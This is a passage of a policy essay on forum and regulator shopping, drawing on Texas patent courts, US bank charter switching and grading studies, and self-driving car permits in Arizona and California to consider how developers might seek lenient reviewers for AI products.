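Klerman and Reilly use the term "forum selling" for anything a court does to attract cases. Some of it is harmless, as when New York attracts commercial disputes by offering expert judges and efficient procedures. Two companies signing a contract will agree only on a court that both expect to be fair. In a patent suit, however, the plaintiff alone chooses the court, so a judge who wants more cases has a reason to favour plaintiffs. Most judges don't want more cases, but if plaintiffs can file anywhere, the few judges who do can attract a large share of the national total. Forum selling can therefore do harm even if most courts don't lower their standards to compete.

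Federal judges receive no fee per case, and the article suggests other motives. Patent cases are more interesting than most of a rural court's work, and they bring prestige and visitors. A local hotel manager said that law firms trying a patent case had supplied 90% of a month's business. Samsung, a frequent defendant, sponsored an ice rink across from the Marshall courthouse.

The evidence of favouritism is mostly about procedure. Judges can end a weak case before trial by granting summary judgment, which defendants seek far more often than patent owners do. Eastern Texas judges resolved 0.8% of patent cases this way between 2000 and mid-2015, compared with 3.7% elsewhere. They also required parties to ask permission before requesting summary judgment, but only in patent cases. When defendants asked to move a case to a more convenient court, the judges often refused. Starting in 2008, the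 federal appeals court for patents responded with ten orders to transfer cases, an extraordinary step, but the share of cases that the district transferred then fell from 9% to 5%. Judges can favour one side fairly safely through procedural decisions because appeals courts seldom overturn them.

The court's defenders attribute its popularity to speed, expertise and predictability. Klerman and Reilly reply that these should appeal to accused companies as well as patent owners. A company accused of infringement can sue first and ask a court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. In 2012 and 2013, accused companies filed 37 such suits against patent owners based in Eastern Texas. They could have filed all of them there but filed only two. The test is clever, but a company might avoid its opponent's home town and the local jurors whatever it thinks of the judges.

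Studies of outcomes disagree too. One found that the district was not significantly more likely to issue final rulings for patent owners. A more comprehensive study, which also counted refusals of summary judgment, found that it was. Many practitioners like such courts. After the 2022 order, 17 of 19 patent lawyers interviewed by The Texas Lawbook said it was a mistake to take the cases away from Albright, whom they considered efficient and even-handed. Most of the 19 represented companies on both sides of patent suits.

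Bankruptcy cases show how hard it can be to tell whether a court is to blame for bad outcomes. In the early 1990s most large American companies in bankruptcy filed in Delaware, and 54% of those that reorganised there failed again within five years, compared with 31% in New York and 14% in other courts. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki blamed Delaware's judges, who were competing for cases. Others answered that companies likely to fail again had chosen Delaware because it was quick and cheap. Similarly, if the medical agents approved by one AI reviewer harmed more patients than those approved by another, the first reviewer might be lenient, or it might attract worse products.

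Random assignment helps separate these explanations because it gives every judge a similar mix of cases. Ganglmair and colleagues compared Waco cases after the lottery began and found that those randomly assigned to Albright had earlier trial dates. Defendants in those cases were also less likely to argue that the patent covered something that cannot legally be patented. So the judge accounted for at least part of the difference.

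Forum selling also happens outside Texas, and it can end. *Forum Selling Abroad* reports that German judges seem to compete for patent and press cases by interpreting procedural rules in the plaintiff's favour. Eastern Virginia was popular with patent owners in the 1990s until its judges, facing congestion, began to transfer more cases and to assign cases across the whole district. According to *Forum Crowding*, congestion may also hurt plaintiffs who have less choice of court, because some crowded courts may give their cases too little attention.

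### Orders that bind the whole country

Choosing the judge matters even more when one judge can block a government policy nationwide. Since 2019 Matthew Kacsmaryk has been the only judge in Amarillo, in the Northern District of Texas. Conservative activists took their cases there, and he issued nationwide orders on immigration and suspended federal approval of the abortion pill mifepristone.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, called for district-wide random assignment of judges in civil suits that seek to block or compel state or federal action. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) announced that judges "would be assigned" this way. Three days later, Van Tatenhove's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (2024) told district courts only that they "should" do it, and the Conference confirmed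 that the policy was advisory. The Northern District of Texas, whose practice had drawn the most attention, was therefore free to ignore the policy, and its judges decided to change nothing, as Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US Courts’ anti-judge-shopping guidelines* (2024) reports.

The Supreme Court later held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably have no power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs before them complete relief. A plaintiff can still choose a sympathetic judge, but the order may protect only that plaintiff. The ruling left open other routes to broader relief, including class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The policy at issue in *CASA* was an order restricting birthright citizenship, and within weeks a judge in New Hampshire blocked it nationwide through a class action.

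Challenges to many federal agencies' decisions start in an appeals court, and several courts may have authority to review the same decision. Congress once gave such cases to the court with the first filing, so lawyers raced to file. Under the current statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2112(a)(3), if the agency receives petitions filed in two or more appeals courts within ten days of its decision, a panel of judges picks one of those courts at random. The other courts send their cases to it. Each court gets one entry in the draw, however many petitions it has received.

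Lawyers can still improve their odds in the draw by filing in more courts. If a rule's opponents file in three courts they like and its supporters file in one, the opponents have a 75% chance of getting a court they chose. In 2021, the two sides in a dispute over a federal vaccine-or-test rule for large employers together filed in every regional appeals court. The draw moved the case from a court that had blocked the rule to one that let it go ahead. The Supreme Court then blocked the rule again.

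### How far AI approval resembles a lawsuit

The defendant in a patent suit has money at stake and reason to object to the choice of court. Accused companies asked Eastern Texas to transfer their cases and, when it refused, went to the appeals court. In *TC Heartland*, an accused company took its objection to the Delaware court as far as the Supreme Court and won. The developer of the medical agent faces no such opponent. The developer can appeal if a reviewer wrongly refuses the agent, but the people with a reason to appeal a wrongful approval are patients, who may not know that the review took place.

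Outsiders can sometimes challenge an approval, but the mifepristone case shows how hard that is. The Supreme Court threw it out in 2024 because the doctors and medical groups who sued could not show that the drug's approval had injured them in a way the law recognises. Opponents of an AI system might also shop for a judge willing to suspend its approval, as mifepristone's opponents did.

Courts thus have an opposing party and appeals by either side, two safeguards that AI approval often lacks. Patent owners still shopped for courts for years, which is a reason to expect at least as much shopping where the safeguards are missing, provided the other conditions hold. They may not hold, because a patent judgment has the same force whichever district it comes from, whereas hospitals may give less weight to an approval from a reviewer known to be lenient, as in Lerner and Tirole's model.

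Klerman and Reilly also describe a system in which the same person chooses and pays the decision-maker. Trademark owners who want to take over someone else's web address choose which approved arbitration company will hear the complaint, and in most cases that company picks the arbitrator. Early studies found that trademark owners won more often at the two companies that came to dominate the market, while a third, where they won less often, closed in under two years. A later statistical study found that efficiency explained the companies' success better than bias did, and Klerman and Reilly admit that they cannot fully reconcile the results. They suggest assigning an arbitration company at random after each side has struck out one or two. This would reward companies with a reputation for fairness, but applying it to AI would require someone to strike out reviewers on the patients' behalf.

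Random assignment would probably deter fewer AI developers than patent owners. The calculations in the previous section assumed a fixed pool of applicants, but in Waco the lottery also kept weak cases away, because a patent owner who drew a strict judge could lose the patent. A developer who draws a strict reviewer usually loses only time and a fee, and may be able to apply again. Random assignment also helps only if the reviewers differ, so a lottery between two equally lenient agencies would be no improvement. Delaware had four judges and had always assigned cases at random, but it still attracted patent owners because most of its judges seemed to favour the same practices.

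Klerman and Reilly would rather narrow the choice of court, by making patent owners sue where the defendant has its headquarters or its largest market. Such rules work only if they depend on facts that the chooser cannot easily change. Bankruptcy law, for example, lets a company file where an affiliate has already filed, so a large company can have a small subsidiary file first in the court it prefers and then file there too. An AI developer could just as easily set up a subsidiary near a lenient reviewer. A rule that assigned the reviewer by where the product's patients are would be harder to get around.

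The Texas judges also show that leniency can lie in procedure. They applied the same patent law as other judges but favoured one side through timetables, permissions and refusals to transfer cases. A reviewer of the medical agent could likewise keep the official safety standard and still offer an easier route to approval, by accepting the developer's own test results or by setting a deadline too short for anyone to repeat the tests.

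## Choosing a bank regulator

Differences among bank examiners in the United States are easier to measure than differences among judges. Two judges almost never decide the same case, but at thousands of banks, state and federal examiners take turns grading the same institution on the same scale. Banks can also switch supervisors, and economists have studied those that did.

### Who supervises a bank and who pays

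A US bank operates under a licence called a charter, which determines its main supervisor. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to that state's banking department and to a federal supervisor, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) otherwise. *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin, 2019) contrasts this "dual banking system" with the consolidated systems of Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

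All these supervisors grade banks from 1 (best) to 5 under CAMELS, named after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) describes the line between 2 and 3 as the most important. A bank rated 3 faces more frequent examinations, often pays higher fees and is more likely to receive demands for corrective action.

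Banks have much less reason to seek a strict reviewer than product owners do in Lerner and Tirole's model. The grades are confidential, so customers can't see when a lenient supervisor has given a good one. Insured depositors also have little reason to care, because the FDIC insures deposits under either kind of charter.

The OCC gets almost all of its budget from fees on national banks. Most state banking departments charge fees too, but the Federal Reserve and the FDIC examine state banks for free, so a state charter is usually cheaper. American Banker's *Silent Migration* describes a Nebraska farm bank with $36 million in assets that cut its supervision costs from $30,000 to about $10,000 by giving up its national charter.

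A regulator can lose a large share of its revenue when a big bank leaves. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) reports that New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue when JPMorgan Chase moved to a national charter in 2004. But if a bank fails, the FDIC bears the cost. Mullin cites a theoretical analysis by the economist John Weinberg, who concluded that regulators competing on these terms would race to the bottom.

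A bank that wants to convert its charter needs approval from the regulator it is joining but not from the one it is leaving. The process usually begins with private talks. According to Alix (2026), in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?*, the application later becomes public, the old regulator can object, and the new one does its own examination of the bank.

### Two examiners for the same bank

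Banks choose their charters, and weaker banks might prefer one kind, so comparing the average grades of state and national banks would not show which supervisors are more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law, meant to reduce red tape, under which state and federal examiners alternate at most state-chartered banks. Exams take place every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks, and the schedule determines which examiner comes. A bank's health may change between visits, but there is no reason for it to get worse each time a federal examiner is due.

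The study covered 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. A bank joins the rotation only if its last grade was 1 or 2, so these banks had recently looked healthy. Federal examiners' grades were worse by 0.095 points on average, equivalent to one full grade in about every ten examinations. Because a bank's grade seldom changes, this gap was about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's grades over time. It appeared in all six components and was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

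The counts of changed grades show the same pattern:

| Change in a bank's overall grade | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. By these counts, the ratio was 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for serious ones. State examiners partly offset this by upgrading more often, so a typical bank's grade fell after a federal exam and recovered somewhat after a state one. State examiners still made more downgrades than upgrades, so they were not simply approving every bank.

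After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, though they did not lend less. Some of these changes began up to two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were adjusting their books in anticipation of a stricter examination. If so, the true difference between the two kinds of examiner is larger than the difference in their grades.

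The study shows only that reviewers applying the same written standard can differ in leniency, consistently and in a known direction. It does not show forum shopping, because a bank in the rotation cannot choose its next examiner.

### What the leniency cost and where it came from

A gap in grades could mean that state examiners were too soft or that federal ones were too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by looking at what happened to the banks. In states with a wider gap, more banks failed, banks had repaid less of the bailout money from the 2008 financial crisis, and the FDIC had to sell troubled banks' assets at steeper discounts.

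These comparisons between states are suggestive at best, because a local slump could both cause bank failures and make state examiners reluctant to act. The link with failures also disappears when the regression includes all the measures of distress together, although the link with "problem banks" (those graded 4 or 5) remains.

The evidence on individual banks is better. A bank was more likely to become a problem bank later if federal examiners had been harsher on it than state examiners. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher likelihood, after allowing for the bank's earlier grades and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction. This fits the idea that leniency delayed necessary corrections. However, banks are classed as problem banks because examiners grade them badly, so the test is not fully independent of examiners' opinions. Agarwal and colleagues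 do not claim to have proved causation.

They found that the local economy was the biggest factor in state examiners' leniency. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% wider. State supervisors seem to have been protecting local jobs and lending, which made them most lenient when banks were most likely to need correction. The gap was narrower in states with more experienced examiners, and there was weaker evidence that spending more on training also narrowed it.

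States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because banks hire capable examiners. This does not support the popular "revolving door" theory, which holds that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. Most measures of state corruption were also unrelated to leniency. State examiners were especially lenient with large banks, which could be because large banks pay higher fees, employ more people or are harder to understand.

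These findings matter for AI because they describe leniency without corruption. A state might approve the medical agent too readily because it is short of doctors and software testers. Rules against bribery or officials taking industry jobs would not help with either shortage.

The start of the rotation provides another test. State and federal supervisors had previously both overseen a bank in every period, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that the stricter view prevailed. Once the supervisors began alternating, the stricter one examined the bank only every other time. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks over the two years before and after their first rotation with similar national banks and thrifts (savings banks that specialise in home loans), whose supervision had not changed. The rotating banks' grades improved by 0.08 points relative to the others, and they reported fewer bad loans.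 Their costs also fell, which was the purpose of the reform. A government that lets two AI agencies take turns, to spare developers a double review, should similarly expect lower costs but more lenient oversight.

### The state supervisors' reply

The state supervisors' professional association rejected the study in a letter about its first version, which had also accused state supervisors of being captured by the banks (CSBS, 2012). The association objected that state and federal examiners work together. They share findings, attend each other's meetings with bank managers and often agree on a grade together, so attributing the grade to one side is misleading. It added that grades can change between visits. In Rehm's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, a Federal Reserve official similarly said that the difference comes down to whose letterhead is on the report.

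This may well be how examiners work, but it does not explain the results. If the two sides settled every grade together, it would make no difference whose turn it was. Cooperation should shrink the gap in grades, so the examiners' separate judgments probably differ by more than the grades do. Study co-author Amit Seru told Rehm that changes in banks' health could not explain why the difference ran in one direction for 15 years.

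CSBS had a stronger argument when it denied that the harsher grade must be the correct one. Examiners have to judge managers and local conditions, and state examiners may know both better. CSBS also objected to the paper's opening example, the collapse of Washington Mutual, because no state had supervised that bank. It added that the banks that had needed the most help from taxpayers were very large, and that their federal supervisors had never taken formal action against them. So although federal examiners were stricter with the small and medium-sized banks in the rotation, they were not necessarily stricter with all banks.

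The 2013 version of the study, published after the letter, no longer blamed capture and reported no support for it.

### Banks that switch

GAO's *OCC Preemption Rules*, a study by Congress's audit office, found that under 2% of banks switched between state and federal charters from 1990 to 2004. Rosen counts more switches, 2,298 between 1977 and 2003, because he also includes state banks that moved between the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. About a third of those switches followed a merger, when two banks with different regulators had to choose one.

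Bank managers usually give respectable reasons for switching, such as gaining new powers, saving on compliance or expanding across the country. Rosen's figures mostly support them. He found that, excluding mergers, a bank's return on assets rose by about a tenth in the years after a switch. Its risk of failure did not increase, although banks held less capital afterwards. He concluded that competition between regulators had been beneficial, especially after 1991. But his data end in 2003, after a decade in which few banks failed, so they could not show how the switchers would cope with a crisis. His earlier study, summarised in American Banker's *Research Scan*, found that banks switching between 1980 and 1993 did worse than similar banks. He suspected that the switchers were hiding bad news from examiners who did not know them.

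*Charter Flips by National Banks* (Whalen, 2002) followed about 2,300 national banks from 1994 to 2001, of which 110 moved to a state charter. Banks were generally more likely to leave if they had poor grades, particularly for management, or were under formal enforcement action. This would be expected from banks seeking an easier supervisor. However, banks with many bad loans were less likely to leave, perhaps because a new regulator would have been wary of them. Whalen worked for the OCC, the regulator these banks were leaving, but his results do not favor it, since they also suggest that competition from state charters drew banks away.

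Rezende studied whether banks benefit from switching charters, using examinations of small and medium-sized banks from 1993 to 2012. Among national banks graded 3, two thirds of those that switched to a state charter got a better grade at the next examination, compared with a third of those that kept their charter. Among state banks graded 3, 50% of those that switched to a national charter improved, compared with 36% of those that didn't switch. Few badly graded banks switched, so the percentages for those that did are based on small numbers.

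Banks that moved from lenient state examiners to strict federal ones also gained, so the leniency of state examiners does not fully explain the gains from switching. Rezende argues that regulators compete by treating newcomers better than the banks they already supervise. But regulators are also supposed to turn away unsound banks, so the banks that switch would look better than average even without better treatment.

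Rezende used fees to separate these explanations. Fees depend mainly on a bank's size, but the schedules have odd jumps. New York's rises sharply at $50 million in assets, so a bank just above that point has a reason to switch that is unrelated to its safety. Using only this kind of variation, he estimated that switching raised a bank's chance of a grade of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. An effect that large deserves some caution, particularly as he had to apply the states' 2013 fee schedules to every earlier year. The advantage didn't extend to the top grade. State banks graded 1 were much less likely to keep that grade if they took a national charter.

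Later failures suggest that some of the good grades were undeserved. Rezende reports that among banks graded 2 in 2006, 10% of those that had changed charter in the previous three years failed by 2012, compared with 6% of the others. Among banks graded 1, the figures were 6% and 1%. The groups of switchers were evidently small, since each failure changes their failure rate by a percentage point or more.

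A new regulator can also be lenient by accident. Vineyard Bank received a grade of 2 from the OCC before it converted in 2006. An OCC official later said the examiners had not known about some of the measures its previous regulators had taken to deal with its problems. Silverton Bank converted in 2007 with a 2, even though OCC examiners had noticed significant weaknesses. Its next full examination came 17 months after the last one, instead of within the required 12, and its grade fell from 2 to 5. Both banks failed in 2009. A reviewer taking over the medical agent from another agency could make the same mistakes even if it had no wish to attract developers.

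Banks may also shop when they first choose a charter. Agarwal and colleagues found that states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones attracted more new and relocating banks. This is the study's only direct evidence of shopping, and it is fairly weak, because the result is only marginally significant after controlling for the number of banks already in each state. The result might also have another explanation, since a booming state might attract new banks and then suffer the kind of slump that makes examiners lenient. Cost is another possible motive for choosing a charter. Whalen (2010), in *Why Do De Novo Banks Choose a National Charter?*, found that new banks had turned towards state charters after 2003, and he attributed part of the national charter's disadvantage to the higher cost of supervision.

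### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The clearest case of a bank choosing a lenient regulator involves the now-defunct Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Congress created the OTS in 1989 to charter and supervise thrifts, after a wave of savings and loan failures. It had a reputation for strictness at first. But it depended on fees, and after its fee income fell, by some accounts it began to attract new "customers" with lax supervision, as Mullin reports.

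Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, moved to OTS supervision in 2007. The official inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, gave two reasons for the move. The OCC had been looking harder at the property appraisals behind Countrywide's loans, and the Federal Reserve disliked its "option" mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. Under the OTS, Countrywide could change the terms of problem loans to put off foreclosures, which made its finances look healthier than they were. The move had an element of regulatory arbitrage, because Countrywide changed its legal form by becoming a thrift. But if the inquiry was right about the reasons, it was mainly forum shopping, because the company was escaping particular supervisors' opinions of its loans.

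Washington Mutual had been under the OTS for most of its life, so its failure in 2008, the largest of any American bank, shows what a weak supervisor can miss rather than what a bank can gain by choosing its regulator. A second reviewer protects the public only if it can act on its doubts. The FDIC was the bank's second supervisor, but it had only backup authority, which its own board's policy had restricted. Congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on conflict between the two agencies, which delayed corrective action until it was too late. Without a last-minute sale to JPMorgan Chase, the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund.

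The grades the OTS gave would not have been enough to reveal its leniency. In a simple comparison of all American banks and thrifts, Agarwal and colleagues found that the OTS graded more harshly than the average state regulator. When they adjusted for differences between institutions, it appeared more lenient, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. Its leniency is known mainly from investigations after the failures.

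The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, abolished the OTS, which the OCC absorbed in 2011. Many small banks then reportedly moved from federal to state charters. In the decade after the crisis, about 25 banks a year switched from national to state charters, while only two a year went the other way.

### Limits on switching

Colonial Bank of Alabama used every available supervisor, moving from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve in 1997, to the OCC in 2003 and back to the FDIC in 2008. OCC examiners had found serious risks in its loans and management, and were preparing a downgrade and a cease-and-desist order, which would have required it to stop unsafe practices. The bank left before they could complete either. It failed in August 2009, in one of the largest collapses of the crisis.

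A month earlier, the federal regulators had issued a joint statement on conversions, saying they would no longer "entertain" a request from a bank with serious enforcement action pending. A bank that did convert was to keep its existing grade. The new regulator was to consult the FDIC and, where relevant, the Federal Reserve before accepting a bank that its current supervisor had graded, or planned to grade, 3 or worse. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act then made similar restrictions law.

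The wording about planned grades and pending actions matters. A rule that covered only orders already in force would have let Colonial switch regulators, because the OCC had not yet issued one. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover developers that withdraw an application when refusal looks likely, as well as those already refused.

The restrictions apply to banks already in trouble, so a bank that expects trouble can still switch early. Mark Kanaly, a lawyer who advises banks, told Alix that banks should convert while in good standing, because applying just before a regulator criticises them looks like an escape. The advice is sound, but it is as useful to a dishonest bank as to an honest one. The restrictions also do not affect a new bank's first choice of charter. It is unclear whether they have reduced the benefits of switching, because Rezende's data end in 2012 and mostly cover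 the years before the restrictions.

### Charter competition in 2025 and 2026

The OCC is trying to attract banks again. It received one application for a new national charter in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 22 more by early August 2026, according to OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency, said in an OCC announcement (2026) that it was "once again open for business". Many applicants deal in digital assets such as stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. The OCC conditionally approved five such companies in December 2025, three of which were converting from state trust charters, according to Orrick's *OCC conditionally approves five bank charter applications focused on digital assets* (2025). The OCC said it had reviewed all five as rigorously as any other applicant.

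An increase in applications does not prove that standards have fallen. Earlier regulators had discouraged new banks, and 22 applications is far below the 138 filed in 1998. But Bank Director's *Applicants Race to Secure National Bank Charters* (2026) describes companies hurrying to win approval while President Trump is in office. They are timing their applications to choose who reviews them, which a rule against switching between agencies cannot prevent.

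State law is another reason to seek a national charter. National banks are exempt from some state banking laws, and state-chartered lenders have long been able to charge out-of-state borrowers the interest rates their home state allows. In 2023 Colorado passed a law applying its own rate caps to out-of-state lenders with state charters, and other states followed after an appeals court sided with Colorado. Because the law does not apply to national banks, one consultant told Alix that consumer lenders now have "a very significant incentive" to become one. This is regulatory arbitrage, similar to patent plaintiffs in Texas turning to other courtrooms after Waco began assigning patent cases to judges at random. The OCC has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's caps and says it will defend the exemption for state-chartered banks as well as national banks, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

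Kanaly sees as many national banks considering state charters as state banks considering national ones. The head of one New York bank told Alix that he would not change regulator just because the mood in Washington had improved. A charter lasts longer than an administration, so a bank that picks a lenient supervisor today may have a strict one later.

Federal regulators also want to change how they grade banks. *How US Bank Examination is Changing* (Starling Insights, 2026) describes a 2026 proposal under which the management grade would lose its special weight in the overall result. Examiners could generally lower that grade only for problems with a demonstrable link to the bank's finances. Federal and state examiners disagreed most about management, so the change might bring their grades closer together, possibly by making federal examiners more lenient.

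## Choosing a state or a country

AI companies that threaten to move to a more lenient state or country would gain a more lenient reviewer only if the law let them operate elsewhere under their new home's rules. Banks can often do this with interest rates. A bank with a Utah charter can often lend to someone in Ohio at the rate Utah allows, but a restaurant chain from Utah must satisfy Ohio's health inspectors before it opens there.

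### Home-state and market-state rules

Under a home-state rule, the place where a company is based approves it for all its customers, so the company can change its reviewer by moving. The EU licenses crypto companies this way, so a licence from Malta is valid in every member state. Under a market-state rule, each place governs what companies sell there, wherever they are based. If the developer of the medical agent moves from California to Texas, it still needs California's permission to treat Californians. A home-state rule therefore creates two of the conditions for harmful shopping, choice and portability, and a market-state rule removes both.

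A company facing a strict rule in a state where it sells has other options. Lancieri and colleagues describe these as moves in a game in which the government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then decides whether to pursue the evaders. A company can also leave the market, as Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws, but it then loses the customers there.

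The main weakness of a market-state rule is evasion, because the rule works only as well as the state can enforce it. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish the businesses that adapt an AI model to a particular use from the few companies that build the most advanced models. Even a small country can police the first group, because its courts can reach those businesses and the ones that obey the law have a reason to complain about rivals that don't. Foreign model developers are much harder to control, and only a handful of governments can enforce their rules abroad. Hacker and colleagues advise the others to work together to influence international technical standards, since most standards bodies give each country one vote. A small country could therefore stop a local hospital from using the medical agent, but it would struggle to make an American company retrain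 the underlying model.

### The race-to-the-bottom debate

The argument that governments will lower their standards to attract companies draws heavily on American company law. Under its home-state rule, a company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Most large listed companies choose Delaware, which earns a good part of its revenue from them. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had won this business by favouring managers, who decide where to incorporate, at the expense of shareholders. He said other states had copied it in a "race for the bottom", and he wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

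Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers enrich themselves at investors' expense, shares in Delaware companies would sell for less and the companies would find it harder to raise money. Managers would then have a reason to pick a state whose law investors liked. The reasoning resembles Lerner and Tirole's, in which a lenient certifier's approval is worth less because buyers know it is lenient.

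Share prices have not settled the dispute. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, which supports Winter. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that only smaller companies had this advantage and that it disappeared after 1996. More recent events seem closer to Cary's account. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The following year, Delaware passed a law making it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. Supporters of the law said it restored predictability.

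Even if Winter was right about shareholders, his argument does not carry over well to AI safety. Shareholders can pay less for shares in a badly governed company. A patient whose hospital uses the medical agent does not set the agent's price, and a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car has no dealings with its maker.

Richard Revesz's *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992) makes a different case for competition between states, based on pollution rules. A state that relaxes its rules to attract a factory gets the smoke as well as the jobs, so it has reason to weigh one against the other. Federal minimum standards would not end the competition, because states could still attract factories by cutting taxes or weakening worker protections. Revesz made an exception for pollution that drifts across state lines, since the state that permits it escapes part of the harm. An AI approval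 that other states must accept falls under this exception. If Utah's approval of the medical agent were valid nationwide, nearly all the patients at risk would live outside Utah.

Competition can also raise standards. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) calls this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers in Detroit and Japan wanted to sell in California, so they built cars that met its limits, and Congress later raised the national standards towards California's. This required a market-state rule, which applies to products sold in the state wherever they are made, because California could not have regulated factories in Detroit. It also required a market too big to abandon and a product that was costly to make in several versions.

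AI meets the last requirement only in part. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. But Apple and Meta have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Switching off a software feature in one region is easier than making two kinds of phone. A strict rule on how developers train a model might have more effect abroad, since training a large model twice is expensive. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that Europe's AI rules will become the world's in the short to medium term.

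Most of these arguments are about what governments have reason to do. David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) tested whether an American state's enforcement changed with that of the states it competed with for investment, and found that it did. Konisky used annual figures from 1985 to 2000 on how actively states enforced three federal laws, covering air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, so all the states were applying a common standard.

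A race to the bottom also predicts that states will become more lenient when their competitors do, for fear of losing factories, but will feel no pressure to tighten up when competitors get stricter. Konisky found responses in both directions, so the states seemed to be following one another without necessarily becoming more lenient overall. Some of this may not have been competition. Officials learn from neighbouring states, and a regional recession or pressure from Washington could move several states together, although a study of this kind tries to allow for such influences.

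### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with a human operator at the wheel. California required a permit for such tests, but Uber refused to apply, arguing that its cars were not legally "autonomous" because a person had to monitor them. Within days the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them. Arizona did not require a special permit for tests with an operator on board.

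On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The car's operator was watching a video on a phone. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors. It recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test, submit a plan for managing risks such as inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the applications.

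Uber had returned to California by the time of the fatal crash in Arizona, so the case is a weaker example of a company fleeing a strict reviewer than it first appears. Uber had applied for California's permit after all, received it in March 2017 and resumed small-scale testing in San Francisco. The permit at the time dealt mainly with insurance, operator training and reporting, and the state did not test the software itself. The same car with the same operator might therefore have killed someone in California. The board's finding shows that Arizona's oversight was too weak, but not that California's would have prevented the death.

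Uber's move was mostly regulatory arbitrage, because Arizona had no equivalent permit for a lenient official to grant. It also shows a limit of market-state rules. Both states regulated cars on their own roads, and permission to drive in Tempe did not apply in San Francisco, but what Uber learned in Tempe could improve its cars everywhere. A developer can test a product in the most permissive place and later sell it in stricter ones, leaving people near the test site with much of the risk. Arizona at least bore the consequences of its own policy, as Revesz would want, and its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

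### Waymo's freeway pause

Nearly a decade later, California again restricted a self-driving company, but this one did not take its business to other states. On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite corrective measures after similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

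The order had no force outside California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Despite its headline, Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the company extended the pause voluntarily while it evaluated the cars' performance. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

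The strict reviewer's decision therefore had an effect in other states, even though none of them had to accept it. The most likely reason is that the fault was in the technology, and a car that misreads a construction zone near San Francisco may also misread one in Phoenix. In June, Waymo had told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. To return to California's freeways, it must convince the DMV that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and a crash in Texas would probably have made that harder. Waymo would also lose its paying customers in San Francisco and Los Angeles if it moved to Arizona, whereas Uber had been running only a small experiment that it could load onto trucks.

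This is a weaker and less reliable version of Vogel's effect. California changed what happened on Texas roads through information and publicity, without changing Texas law. Waymo could have kept its cars on the freeways in Austin, and a company with less to lose in California might have done so. If one state found a fault in the medical agent, patients in other states could not count on the developer to withdraw it everywhere.

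### OpenAI and the Irish regulator

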